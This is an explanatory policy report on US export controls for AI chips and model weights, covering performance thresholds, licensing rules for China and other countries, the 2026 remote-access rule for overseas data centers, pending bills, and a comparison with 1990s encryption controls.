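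This control applies to memory shipped to Macau and the D:5 countries. It exempts stacks already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. An H20 could therefore go to China with its memory attached, while the same memory on its own needed a license. The rule hurts Chinese companies that design their own AI chips more than those that buy Nvidia's. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, BIS meant the December 2024 rules to delay China's development of advanced AI and to impair its domestic chip industry. Only a blanket control can serve the second aim, because it targets the industry's capacity regardless of how customers use the chips.

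### Gaming chips

A graphics card for video games does the same kind of arithmetic as a data center chip. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, performs about 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 5,285, which is higher than an A100's.

For AI work, the card is usually worse than the A100. It has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 in the larger version of the A100, reads that memory at half the speed, and has no fast link to other cards. Its TPP is too high a measure of the danger it poses, whereas the H20's was too low.

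The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has an exemption for gaming chips. A chip that is not designed or marketed for data centers is exempt from the processor controls if its TPP is under 4,800, whatever its density. Such a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a, but an exporter may be able to use NAC or a related exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA). BIS said in 2024 that ACA covers shipments that don't require notice to the agency.

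Nvidia again designed products to stay under the threshold. At the end of 2023 it released the RTX 4090 D in China with about a ninth of the processing cores disabled, which gave it a TPP of roughly 4,700. The next model, the RTX 5090 D, had a TPP of about 4,750.

"Designed or marketed" is the only part of the processor test that concerns use, and it refers to the seller's intended use. Nobody has to show that the buyer will use the cards for gaming, so the exemption makes it easier for a workshop to get cards that it can then take apart, fit with smaller coolers and pack into servers.

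### Many weak chips in place of a few strong ones

The cut-offs in 3A090 apply to individual chips, but large AI projects use thousands. About 6.7 H20s have the same arithmetic speed as one H100. The training run described earlier, which occupies 16,000 H100s for 65 days, would need about 107,000 H20s to finish in the same time, if they worked together equally well. The H20s would draw nearly four times as much power at their rated maximums, and the buyer would also need more servers, cables and space. The added expense can be large, but it doesn't make the project impossible for a rich company or a state.

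One BIS control depends on the performance of the whole computer. A seller needs a license for a wide range of chips and computers if it knows they will go into a "supercomputer" in China. BIS defines this as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet (a 4,160-square-foot room with a ten-foot ceiling). By Nvidia's figures, about 4,500 H20s would reach the 32-bit threshold. A chip below every threshold in 3A090 may therefore need a license as part of a large enough order.

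This total is much harder to check than a chip's TPP. One company pointed out in its comments on the 2022 rule that a Chinese customer can buy a system below the limit and quietly add parts from another supplier later. The company asked for a published list of known supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security promised to keep adding supercomputer operators to the Entity List. It said sellers should review the information they receive in the normal course of business, but it did not expect them to get a signed statement from every computer user in China. The newer remote access rule also adds up computing power across a data center, and it too depends on what the seller knows.

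### TPP as a measure of harm

A threshold measures what a chip could do, and the same H100 can be used to read medical scans or to help design a missile. All hardware controls have this problem. A more specific problem is that TPP is a much better measure of a chip's usefulness for some of the harms BIS names than for others.

TPP is a good measure of a chip's usefulness for training large AI models, because training is mostly the kind of arithmetic that TPP counts. It is a worse measure for running models, as the H20 shows, and a bad one for simulating nuclear weapons. Physicists have traditionally run those simulations with 64-bit numbers, which AI doesn't need, and Nvidia has reduced 64-bit capacity in some recent chips to make room for more AI arithmetic. The B300 has twelve times the A100's TPP, but it performs only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations a second, compared with up to 19.5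 trillion for the A100. Software can narrow this gap by imitating 64-bit arithmetic with shorter numbers. The supercomputer control counts 64-bit and 32-bit operations, so it is better suited to restricting chips for weapons simulation.

A performance measure can become outdated when chip designs or uses change, and BIS has had to replace one before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced a measure of computer speed that counted operations on short numbers. Cheap processors had become good at these operations, mainly for handling sound and video, and counting them overstated a machine's scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. Sixteen years later, a chip's value for AI depended on its speed at operations on short numbers, and BIS built TPP around them.

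The performance threshold of 4,800 has been in the rules since 2022, when it was just below the A100's score. The B300 now scores 12.5 times the threshold. If the aim is to keep a lead over China, a fixed threshold becomes stricter over time, because chips that can be exported without a license stay near the 2020 level while American buyers get better ones. But if the aim is to keep a dangerous capability out of reach altogether, the threshold becomes looser as training grows more efficient. A growing number of ordinary products also exceed it, as gaming cards already do. BIS changed the effective threshold for some sales to China with its H200 rule of January 2026.

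Nvidia designed the A800, H800, H20 and both gaming cards to be the best products the rules allowed. This is legal, and it isn't always a defeat for BIS, which wanted Chinese buyers to have weaker chips. The rule failed with the A800 and H800 because Nvidia could comply by cutting something its customers could mostly do without. For the H20, it had to cut 85 percent of the arithmetic performance, which those customers badly wanted for training.

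The best argument for TPP is that anyone can check it before a sale. The rule uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure, so a distributor in Dubai and an official in Washington should get the same answer in a few minutes. A test based on harm would require the distributor to find out how a research institute in Shanghai plans to use a chip over the next five years.

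A foundry may not know a chip's speed, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets some foundries clear a chip by showing that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. They can estimate the count by multiplying the die area by the number of transistors their process fits into a square millimeter. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. BIS has planned for the 30 billion limit, at least, to become outdated. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

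Because a manufacturer's published specifications may be unreliable, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment of H200-class chips sold to China. The laboratory must confirm the chips' total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of their links to other chips.

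## Who may buy: licensing by country, customer and quantity

Whether the sale of a chip under ECCN 3A090 needs a license, and how likely BIS is to grant one, depends on the chip's destination and where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. Under some rules, it also depends on how many chips the buyer wants. Since 2023, BIS has combined these tests in four ways, each based on a different assumption about where the risk lies.

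### Companies with a parent in China

The headquarters test covers companies based in a D:5 country or Macau, and their subsidiaries anywhere in the world. BIS presumes that it will refuse them a license for the most powerful chips. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Ireland therefore can't easily buy chips that an Irish company can buy freely.

This makes sense if the risk lies in who controls the buyer. A parent company in Shenzhen can order its Irish subsidiary to ship the chips home. It can also leave them in Ireland and use them over a network, without any chip crossing a border illegally.

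The test covers only some forms of Chinese ownership. A company headquartered in Singapore with no parent in China passes, even if its founders are Chinese and a Beijing fund holds a minority stake. A Chinese company therefore has a reason to move its headquarters abroad, at least on paper, and the seller has to judge whether the move is real.

Companies doubted that the parent-company test still applied after the Diffusion Rule ended, because the rule had moved the test, for the most powerful chips, from the controls on users and uses into a new worldwide license requirement that BIS then said it would not enforce. In its guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS explained that the non-enforcement policy covered only buyers without a parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

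BIS also said that, until further notice, the guidance did not require genuine data center operators to stop using or servicing their chips. This angered some members of Congress. At a hearing in July 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga asked why Chinese companies could keep Nvidia Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200, if they had obtained them through smuggling or loopholes. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, replied that companies without a license should report the violation themselves, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

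### The Diffusion Rule's quotas

The headquarters test doesn't stop a company with no Chinese parent from buying chips and passing them on. It also doesn't limit how much computing power builds up in countries that Washington only partly trusts. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 dealt with both problems by requiring a license worldwide for the most powerful chips, then creating exceptions and quotas.

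The Artificial Intelligence Diffusion rule divided the world into three groups, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Companies based in the United States or one of 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany, could buy chips for use in those places with almost no restrictions. China and the other arms-embargoed countries stayed under the existing tight controls. Every other country was in a middle group, where licensing depended mainly on the amount of computing power. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 partners. The others, such as Poland and Portugal, were in the middle group with Brazil and India. EU officials worried that the rule would limit access to chips they needed.

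The main limits for the middle group were as follows. The last column converts them at the H100's TPP of 15,824.

| Kind of purchase | Limit | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, without a license | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | About 1,700 |
| Ordinary licensed sales | 790 million TPP per country, 2025 to 2027 | About 50,000 |
| A company with "national" approval | About 5.1 billion TPP per country by the end of 2027 | About 320,000 |
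| A company with "universal" approval | 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the partner group, and less than 7 percent in any one country there | Depends on the company |

Only companies from the partner group that met security standards could get universal approval. A cloud company with a million H100s could have put 250,000 of them in middle-group countries, but fewer than 70,000 in any one country, so it would have needed at least four countries to use its full allowance.

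The quotas make sense if the danger comes from large concentrations of computing power outside a trusted circle. A buyer with 1,700 H100s would need about 20 months to complete the training run described earlier, which takes 65 days on 16,000 chips. A hospital or university could buy a useful number of chips without anyone having to investigate its research. Companies with national approval could get far more, but BIS set their allowances one generation behind what it thought developers needed to train the most advanced models with military uses.

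Buyers could have evaded a per-company limit by setting up more companies. Ten front companies could each have bought 1,700 chips a year, enough together for that training run. Pooling the chips would have been illegal because the small-order exception didn't allow transfers within a country, but BIS would have had to find out. The quotas also applied to buyers that nobody suspected of wrongdoing, so a Swiss company could have reached its limit without ever dealing with China.

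Nobody knows how well the rule would have worked, because BIS told its enforcement officers not to enforce it on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS promised a replacement, but Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the rule was not "worth replacing". The November 2026 rule removed most of the earlier rule from the regulations, including a control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept a manufacturing exception that lets private companies outside the restricted countries receive chips to develop, produce or store products that contain them.

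### Selling to China under conditions

While BIS was abandoning quotas for the middle group, the government was deciding which chips Chinese companies could buy. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell China the H20, a chip designed to stay just under the 2023 thresholds. It cited the risk that buyers would put the chips in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

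The government reversed course within months. In July Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications, so lawyers questioned whether the payment was legal. Few H20s reached China under the deal. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it.

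The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its conditions for the more powerful H200 in January 2026. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS gives as an example, comes close to both limits at about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's B300 exceeds both by a wide margin. Because BIS limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP, a company can't make up for a low TPP with very fast memory, as Nvidia did with the H20.

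BIS also caps the quantity. An exporter's total sales of a chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what it has sold for use in the United States since the chip's release. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy 500,000. Nvidia can't use this policy for another made-for-China design, because a chip with no US sales would have a quota of zero and the policy covers only products that were already on sale in the United States in January 2026. Liu reports in *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* that the company was nevertheless planning to ship small batches of a chip tailored for Chinese customers by the end of the year. Such a chip would have to stay below the 3A090 thresholds or face a presumption of denial.

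The remaining conditions concern the customer. The exporter must:

- confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use, and that no one on the Entity List is involved
- describe how the customer secures the site and screens the people who use the chips remotely
- list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places
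- verify that a customer that rents out the chips won't pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the application didn't name, unless BIS agrees

Every Chinese buyer still needs a license, but an ordinary company now has a realistic chance of getting one, while BIS tries to exclude particular users. This approach assumes that officials can tell military users from civilian ones, despite China's policy of military-civil fusion. Much of the information they rely on comes from the Chinese customer, though BIS says it will routinely check the certifications.

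Controls on named users also depend on BIS keeping its list up to date. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that BIS had added no Chinese companies to the Entity List since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department had delayed listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker ChangXin, to avoid tension with Beijing. The H200 conditions don't automatically exclude a company that officials consider dangerous but haven't listed.

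The January rule does not require a payment to the government, which instead collects the 25 percent tariff. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes routing the chips through the United States as a way to collect it. Because the tariff is on imports, it avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, at least in form.

The policy covers only chips sent from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse licenses for chips sent from a third country or to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. A Chinese company can therefore get an H200 more easily in Shanghai than in Dublin. The parent controls the chip in both places, so the difference makes more sense if BIS mainly wants every chip to pass through an American laboratory and customs office than if it is worried about what the company might do with the chip.

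### What was approved and what arrived

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, reportedly including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received any. In July it approved three more buyers of advanced Nvidia and AMD chips. One was a unit of ZTE, a telecommunications company that pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran.

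Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which cites three people with knowledge of the matter. Case-by-case review lets officials refuse a risky buyer, but they need time to examine each buyer.

Even so, Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports". By then Beijing was the main obstacle. It was also reviewing imports case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), so a shipment needed permission from both governments. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep most of the chips outside the mainland to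 protect the market for Chinese chipmakers.

That left the companies very few places to put the chips. American policy favored chip exports to China, which legally includes Hong Kong, and to Macau, but not to Chinese companies anywhere else. Chinese regulators told the companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. However, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Hong Kong can't supply enough power for them. The 180,000 chips the two companies could still buy would draw 126 megawatts at their rated maximum, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

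Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China grew in the autumn and then stopped. In the quarter that ended in late October, the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Jensen Huang, who had negotiated the H200 arrangement with Trump, had resigned as chief executive the week before. His resignation lasted 11 days, and members of Congress have since questioned him, according to *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026).

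The $2.4 billion is only about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. But if the chips cost about $30,000 each, that sum would buy an AI laboratory 80,000 of them, five times as many as the 16,000-chip training run needs. If customs valued the chips at their sale price, the tariff would have raised about $600 million.

### Five countries with a higher risk of diversion

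BIS's new license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil took effect two days after Kress spoke. The rule that imposed it also restored the older license requirements for country groups D:1 and D:4, which the Diffusion Rule had absorbed into its worldwide system.

For the five countries, BIS treats the destination as a warning sign. The seller needs a license even if the buyer has no connection with China and an ordinary use for the chips, because other buyers in the same country have passed chips on or might do so. This gives officials a chance to examine a front company before the chips leave, but it also burdens every honest buyer in the country.

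BIS also considers who holds the chips. It exempts companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent from the license requirement if the seller reports the transaction. This makes some sense, because American prosecutors can reach an American parent company and search its records much more easily than those of a Malaysian company. But the exemption gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, because their local competitors have to wait for a license.

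French and Japanese companies don't qualify for the exclusion. Under the Diffusion Rule, they could have applied for universal approval and built data centers in Singapore or Brazil within their percentage limits. The new requirement covers far fewer countries but is stricter for small buyers there. A Brazilian university that wants eight H100s now needs a license, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have let it buy up to 1,700 a year without one.

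Smugglers can respond by setting up companies in other countries, such as the Philippines. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can follow the smugglers, but probably only after some chips have gone missing. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion of the rule with penalties that include import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a worse status for the whole country under US export controls.

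Export controls on a country can also change for diplomatic reasons. In July 2026 the administration loosened controls on the United Arab Emirates, making it easier to send Nvidia chips, military equipment and spacecraft there. Kessler defended the decision before Congress, and AsiaOne describes it as a boost to relations between the two allies.

### Bills in Congress

BIS made all these changes without a vote in Congress, and several bills would limit its power to do so. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling to China and other arms-embargoed countries. The Senate included it in its annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final version in December. A month later BIS required H200 exporters to certify that their sales to China would not delay American orders, which achieves part of what the act intended. BIS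 can drop that condition at any time, which it could not do if the condition were set by statute.

The SAFE Chips Act, which Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced in December 2025, would bar the Commerce Department for 30 months from licensing chips for China that are more powerful than those it allowed when the bill was introduced. The ban would cover the H200.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would treat chip sales more like major arms sales. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China, and Congress would have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026. The president could veto such a resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale he wanted. The bill might mainly make the government defend each sale in advance. At the July hearing,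 by contrast, Kessler said only that his department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status.

The Chip Security Act, a separate proposal, is about checking where chips are after they are sold. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills that it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

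## Renting chips in other countries: the remote access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a license to buy an H100 but could rent one in a local data center without a license. US export law covers goods, software and technology that someone ships or transmits. A customer who rents a chip sends in data and gets results back, but the chip stays where it is. In opinions from 2009 and 2014, BIS left such rentals uncontrolled, and it took a similar view of software. As Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a foreign customer could use a program on an American server without this counting as an export, as long as the customer couldn't download the program and received no code or license key.

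This policy made some sense because the owner of a rented chip can cut off a customer, and the customer can't take the chip apart or move it to a weapons laboratory. But an AI company mainly wants a trained model, which is a file. The 800 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example would take less than two hours to transfer at one gigabit a second, and the company could then run the model in China on whatever chips it had.

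License requirements already covered AI training for certain military and intelligence purposes, and BIS warned about such uses in May 2025, according to *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24. Ordinary Chinese internet companies could still rent as many chips in other countries as they liked.

Little is known about the size of this trade. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centers. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that Malaysia alone attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, though that total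 includes projects with no Chinese customers.

Bank lending gives a better idea of the Chinese share. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report on four loans worth $7.8 billion for data centers that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Half of that money would buy 130,000 H200s at $30,000 each.

### Earlier attempts to close the gap

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. It would let BIS control remote access directly, even when there is no shipment of hardware to regulate. The bill was still not law on 4 December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it as pending. Like the bills on chip sales, it will lapse when the current Congress ends unless it is enacted first.

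A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, so it depends on companies being willing to report their own paying customers. One of its sponsors, Representative Josh Gottheimer, said adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy", according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

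In January, BIS required applicants for H200 licenses to list certain remote users. This requirement did not apply to a data center in Malaysia that was not seeking such a license. Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, reported that by August the government was considering wider limits on remote use.

The Information described a draft of the rule in early November. According to 황, the draft covered chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation or better and would have required data centers to check who their users were and what they wanted the chips for. The final rule also covers older chips such as the H100, but the draft listed more countries as risky, including Norway and South Africa.

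Unusually, the final rule originated in the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

### Section 744.24, step by step

The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, applies to chips under 3A090, computers under 4A090, and some related products, software and technology, but not to high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Suppose a Norwegian data center company wants to buy 3,000 H100s and a company in Shenzhen wants to rent 1,000 of them. Norway is not one of the five countries with the new destination-based license requirement, and the buyer has no Chinese parent, so section 744.24 is the only obstacle.

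Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips needs a license if they know that the data center, in any foreign country, will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. American cloud companies have a general exemption from the five-country requirement, but not from this one.

The knowledge test applies at the time of the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect owners. It also counts indirect access. If the Norwegian company rents the chips to a Singaporean reseller that then rents them to a customer in Shenzhen, the seller may still need a license.

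Computing power is significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so it takes 759 of them to exceed the threshold. Only the computing power provided to the restricted companies counts, not the data center's total. BIS describes the recipient as "an entity" in one passage and as "companies" in another, leaving it unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them combined. A cautious operator will therefore add up the computing power it provides to all its Chinese customers.

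**Linked data centers.** An operator can't stay under the threshold by putting 500 chips in each of two buildings and running them as one. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together sites that operate as a unified whole by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data, including over digital links. The firm suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

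Building the chips into an expensive foreign-made server doesn't remove the control if the seller knows about the forbidden use, because the seller then can't rely on the *de minimis* rule.

If the Norwegian company has no Chinese customers when it buys the chips but signs up the Shenzhen company a year later, the Norwegian company itself needs a license. The new use counts as a transfer even if nobody moves the hardware. Whoever has the chips at that point needs the license, including a company that bought them secondhand.

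BIS judges applications for remote access case by case, but a Chinese company that wants to buy the same chips for its own Norwegian subsidiary faces a presumption of denial. Renting is therefore still easier than buying, at least on paper. The data center's owner can still cut off a customer who rents.

**Existing services.** Data centers that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that plans to buy new chips every year or two, but weaker for one that can earn back its investment with the chips it already has.

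### What the permitted amount can do

The limit is low by industry standards. Servers with 758 H100s draw about one megawatt, whereas large AI data centers draw hundreds. The Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in a middle-group country import more than twice the limit each year without a license. Garcia Herrero writes that the limit covers almost any AI data center, which is roughly true of those with a large Chinese customer.

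The 3.6 × 10²⁵-operation training run described at the beginning would take about 3.8 years on 758 H100s, so a company that stayed below the threshold could not use one data center to compete in training the largest models. But much smaller runs can produce very good models. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. At the same efficiency, 758 chips would finish that training in about five months.

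They could also run a large public service. If a company stores the 400-billion-weight model at one byte per weight, a copy fits on a server with eight H100s and leaves room for users' conversations. The limit allows 94 such servers. If each server produced 1,000 tokens a second, about a tenth of what its peak arithmetic speed would allow, the 94 servers would produce about 8 billion tokens a day. That would give 1.6 million people 5,000 tokens each.

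The amount of computing a customer can rent under the limit also depends on the chip. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 60,000, so 200 of them reach the limit without exceeding it. But that TPP is for 4-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, 200 B300s do only as much work as about 500 H100s, so a customer training at that precision can rent less computing under the limit with B300s than with the older H100s.

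### The exemption for recommender systems

The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which BIS considers less of a threat than advanced models, matters a great deal to ByteDance because recommending videos is the core of TikTok's business. It also lets data centers in Southeast Asia keep some lawful Chinese customers.

Section 744.24 mixes the two kinds of control. It covers every company from a restricted country, as a blanket control does, but exempts one use that the government considers harmless. Officials didn't have to identify the dangerous users, but anyone with a different harmless use still needs permission above the threshold.

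The exemption may be hard to enforce, because a chip used to rank videos can later be used to train a language model. Some newer recommender systems use the same basic design as language models. 박 (2026) notes in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* that the exemption has conditions, but an operator would have to either monitor its customers' work closely or trust what they say about it.

BIS's reason for the exemption is also questionable. The rule lists "weaponized disinformation" among the harms it is meant to prevent, and in 2024 Congress passed a law to force the sale of TikTok partly because members feared that Beijing could manipulate its recommendations. The exemption is easier to defend if the government is mainly worried about advanced models.

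### The first effects

Within a week of the rule taking effect, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, the Financial Times reported on 26 November. The manufacturers included Dell and Supermicro, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), a summary of several outlets' reporting. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026).

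The halt went further than the rule, which requires licenses but does not ban sales. It covers whole countries, not just data centers with Chinese customers, so it was probably a response more to the five-country requirement than to section 744.24. Nvidia also had good reason to be cautious because it was in the middle of a spying scandal.

Lenders also became cautious, and banks were asking for clauses on export controls before they would lend. By 25 November, the four loans worth $7.8 billion were delayed, under extra review or short of lenders, but Faisal reports no cancellations. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the Financial Times reported that banks had halted about $500 million in loans to the company Aolani, and CNBC found more Nvidia chips for sale on the secondhand market.

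Nanos and colleagues, analysts at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, relay reports that data centers with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. They also give a figure of at least $11 billion for 2026, right after mentioning the halted shipments and loans. But they derive it from public trade statistics, many of which cover direct imports into China, so it doesn't measure what the rule has cost.

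The longer-term effect depends on whether other customers replace the Chinese ones. 박 reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in the region's existing and new data centers, with Malaysia especially exposed. The Malaysian government said on 12 November that it was considering a law to oversee data centers and their use of powerful chips. Such a law might persuade BIS to grant licenses more readily, since BIS considers a country's own export controls when it reviews applications under the five-country requirement.

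### Objections and remaining gaps

Morrison Foerster objects that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. Two BIS opinions supported the operators' position, and banks lent to them on the understanding that renting was lawful. If BIS now treats some of those arrangements as violations, operators could face penalties for business they did before November. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", but an extension is needed only where the existing controls did not already apply. The government has a stronger case against any operator that knew its chips were going to military or intelligence work, because the narrower rules already covered that.

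The rule also requires data centers to trace the owners of their customers, and of their customers' customers, which is difficult in countries where company records may be secret or out of date. One executive complained to the Financial Times that there was no guidance on how to apply for a license. According to Huxiu's *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026), violators face fines of up to $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and up to 20 years in prison for criminal violations. BIS can also ban a company from dealing in goods subject to the EAR, which would put most AI data centers out of business. A small operator may reasonably decide to refuse every Chinese customer, including those far below the rule's threshold.

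A determined customer could split its work by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies. If the customer connected the sites itself, they might count as linked, but the license requirement depends on what the operator knows, and each operator would see only an ordinary contract. Splitting a single large training run is awkward because the chips have to exchange results constantly and long-distance networks are slow. Researchers have found ways to train with much less communication, though these are less efficient. Serving finished models is far easier to split, since each copy can work alone. Much of the training that teaches models to reason is also easier to split, because many copies attempt problems separately and send back their answers. The rule is therefore best suited to stopping very large training runs in one place, and it may do little about a company that needs many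 small clusters.

A larger gap is inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't cover a chip shipped from a US warehouse to a data center in Virginia. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. American authorities can reach such a site more easily, but the customer can still send the trained weights home, as it could from Malaysia. The government would probably need the Remote Access Security Act, or a similar law, to require an export license for this access.

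## Controls on AI models: weights and access

Chip controls limit who can train and run AI models, but a company that obtains a finished model doesn't need to train its own. The US government has twice tried to control models directly. In January 2025 BIS put the weights of the largest models on its control list. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models.

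Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them within hours at almost no cost, whereas each additional chip has to be manufactured and shipped. If 5 percent of controlled chips reach China, the controls still hold back the other 95 percent, but a single stolen copy of the weights could supply every laboratory that has enough chips to run the model. License requirements don't stop theft, so a control on weights depends mainly on how well the developer protects the file.

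The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and most customers send prompts and get answers back without ever receiving the weights. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts, which a chip seller can't do after delivery. But it usually knows a customer's email address and payment card without knowing their citizenship. Customers can also copy some of a model's ability without its weights by training their own model on a very large number of its answers, a method called distillation.

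### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The US government has tried before to keep easily copied software from foreigners. In the early 1990s, the State Department treated strong encryption as a munition. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. The federal government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The export rules did not restrict printed books, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe legally rebuilt a later version of PGP by scanning its printed code.

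Companies that wanted to export encryption generally had to weaken it to 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. American firms complained that they were losing customers to foreign competitors with stronger products. In 1999 and 2000 two federal appeals courts held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech, though one of them withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. The Commerce Department, which had taken over export controls on civilian encryption in 1996, lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

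This precedent fits open-weight models best. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but he thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

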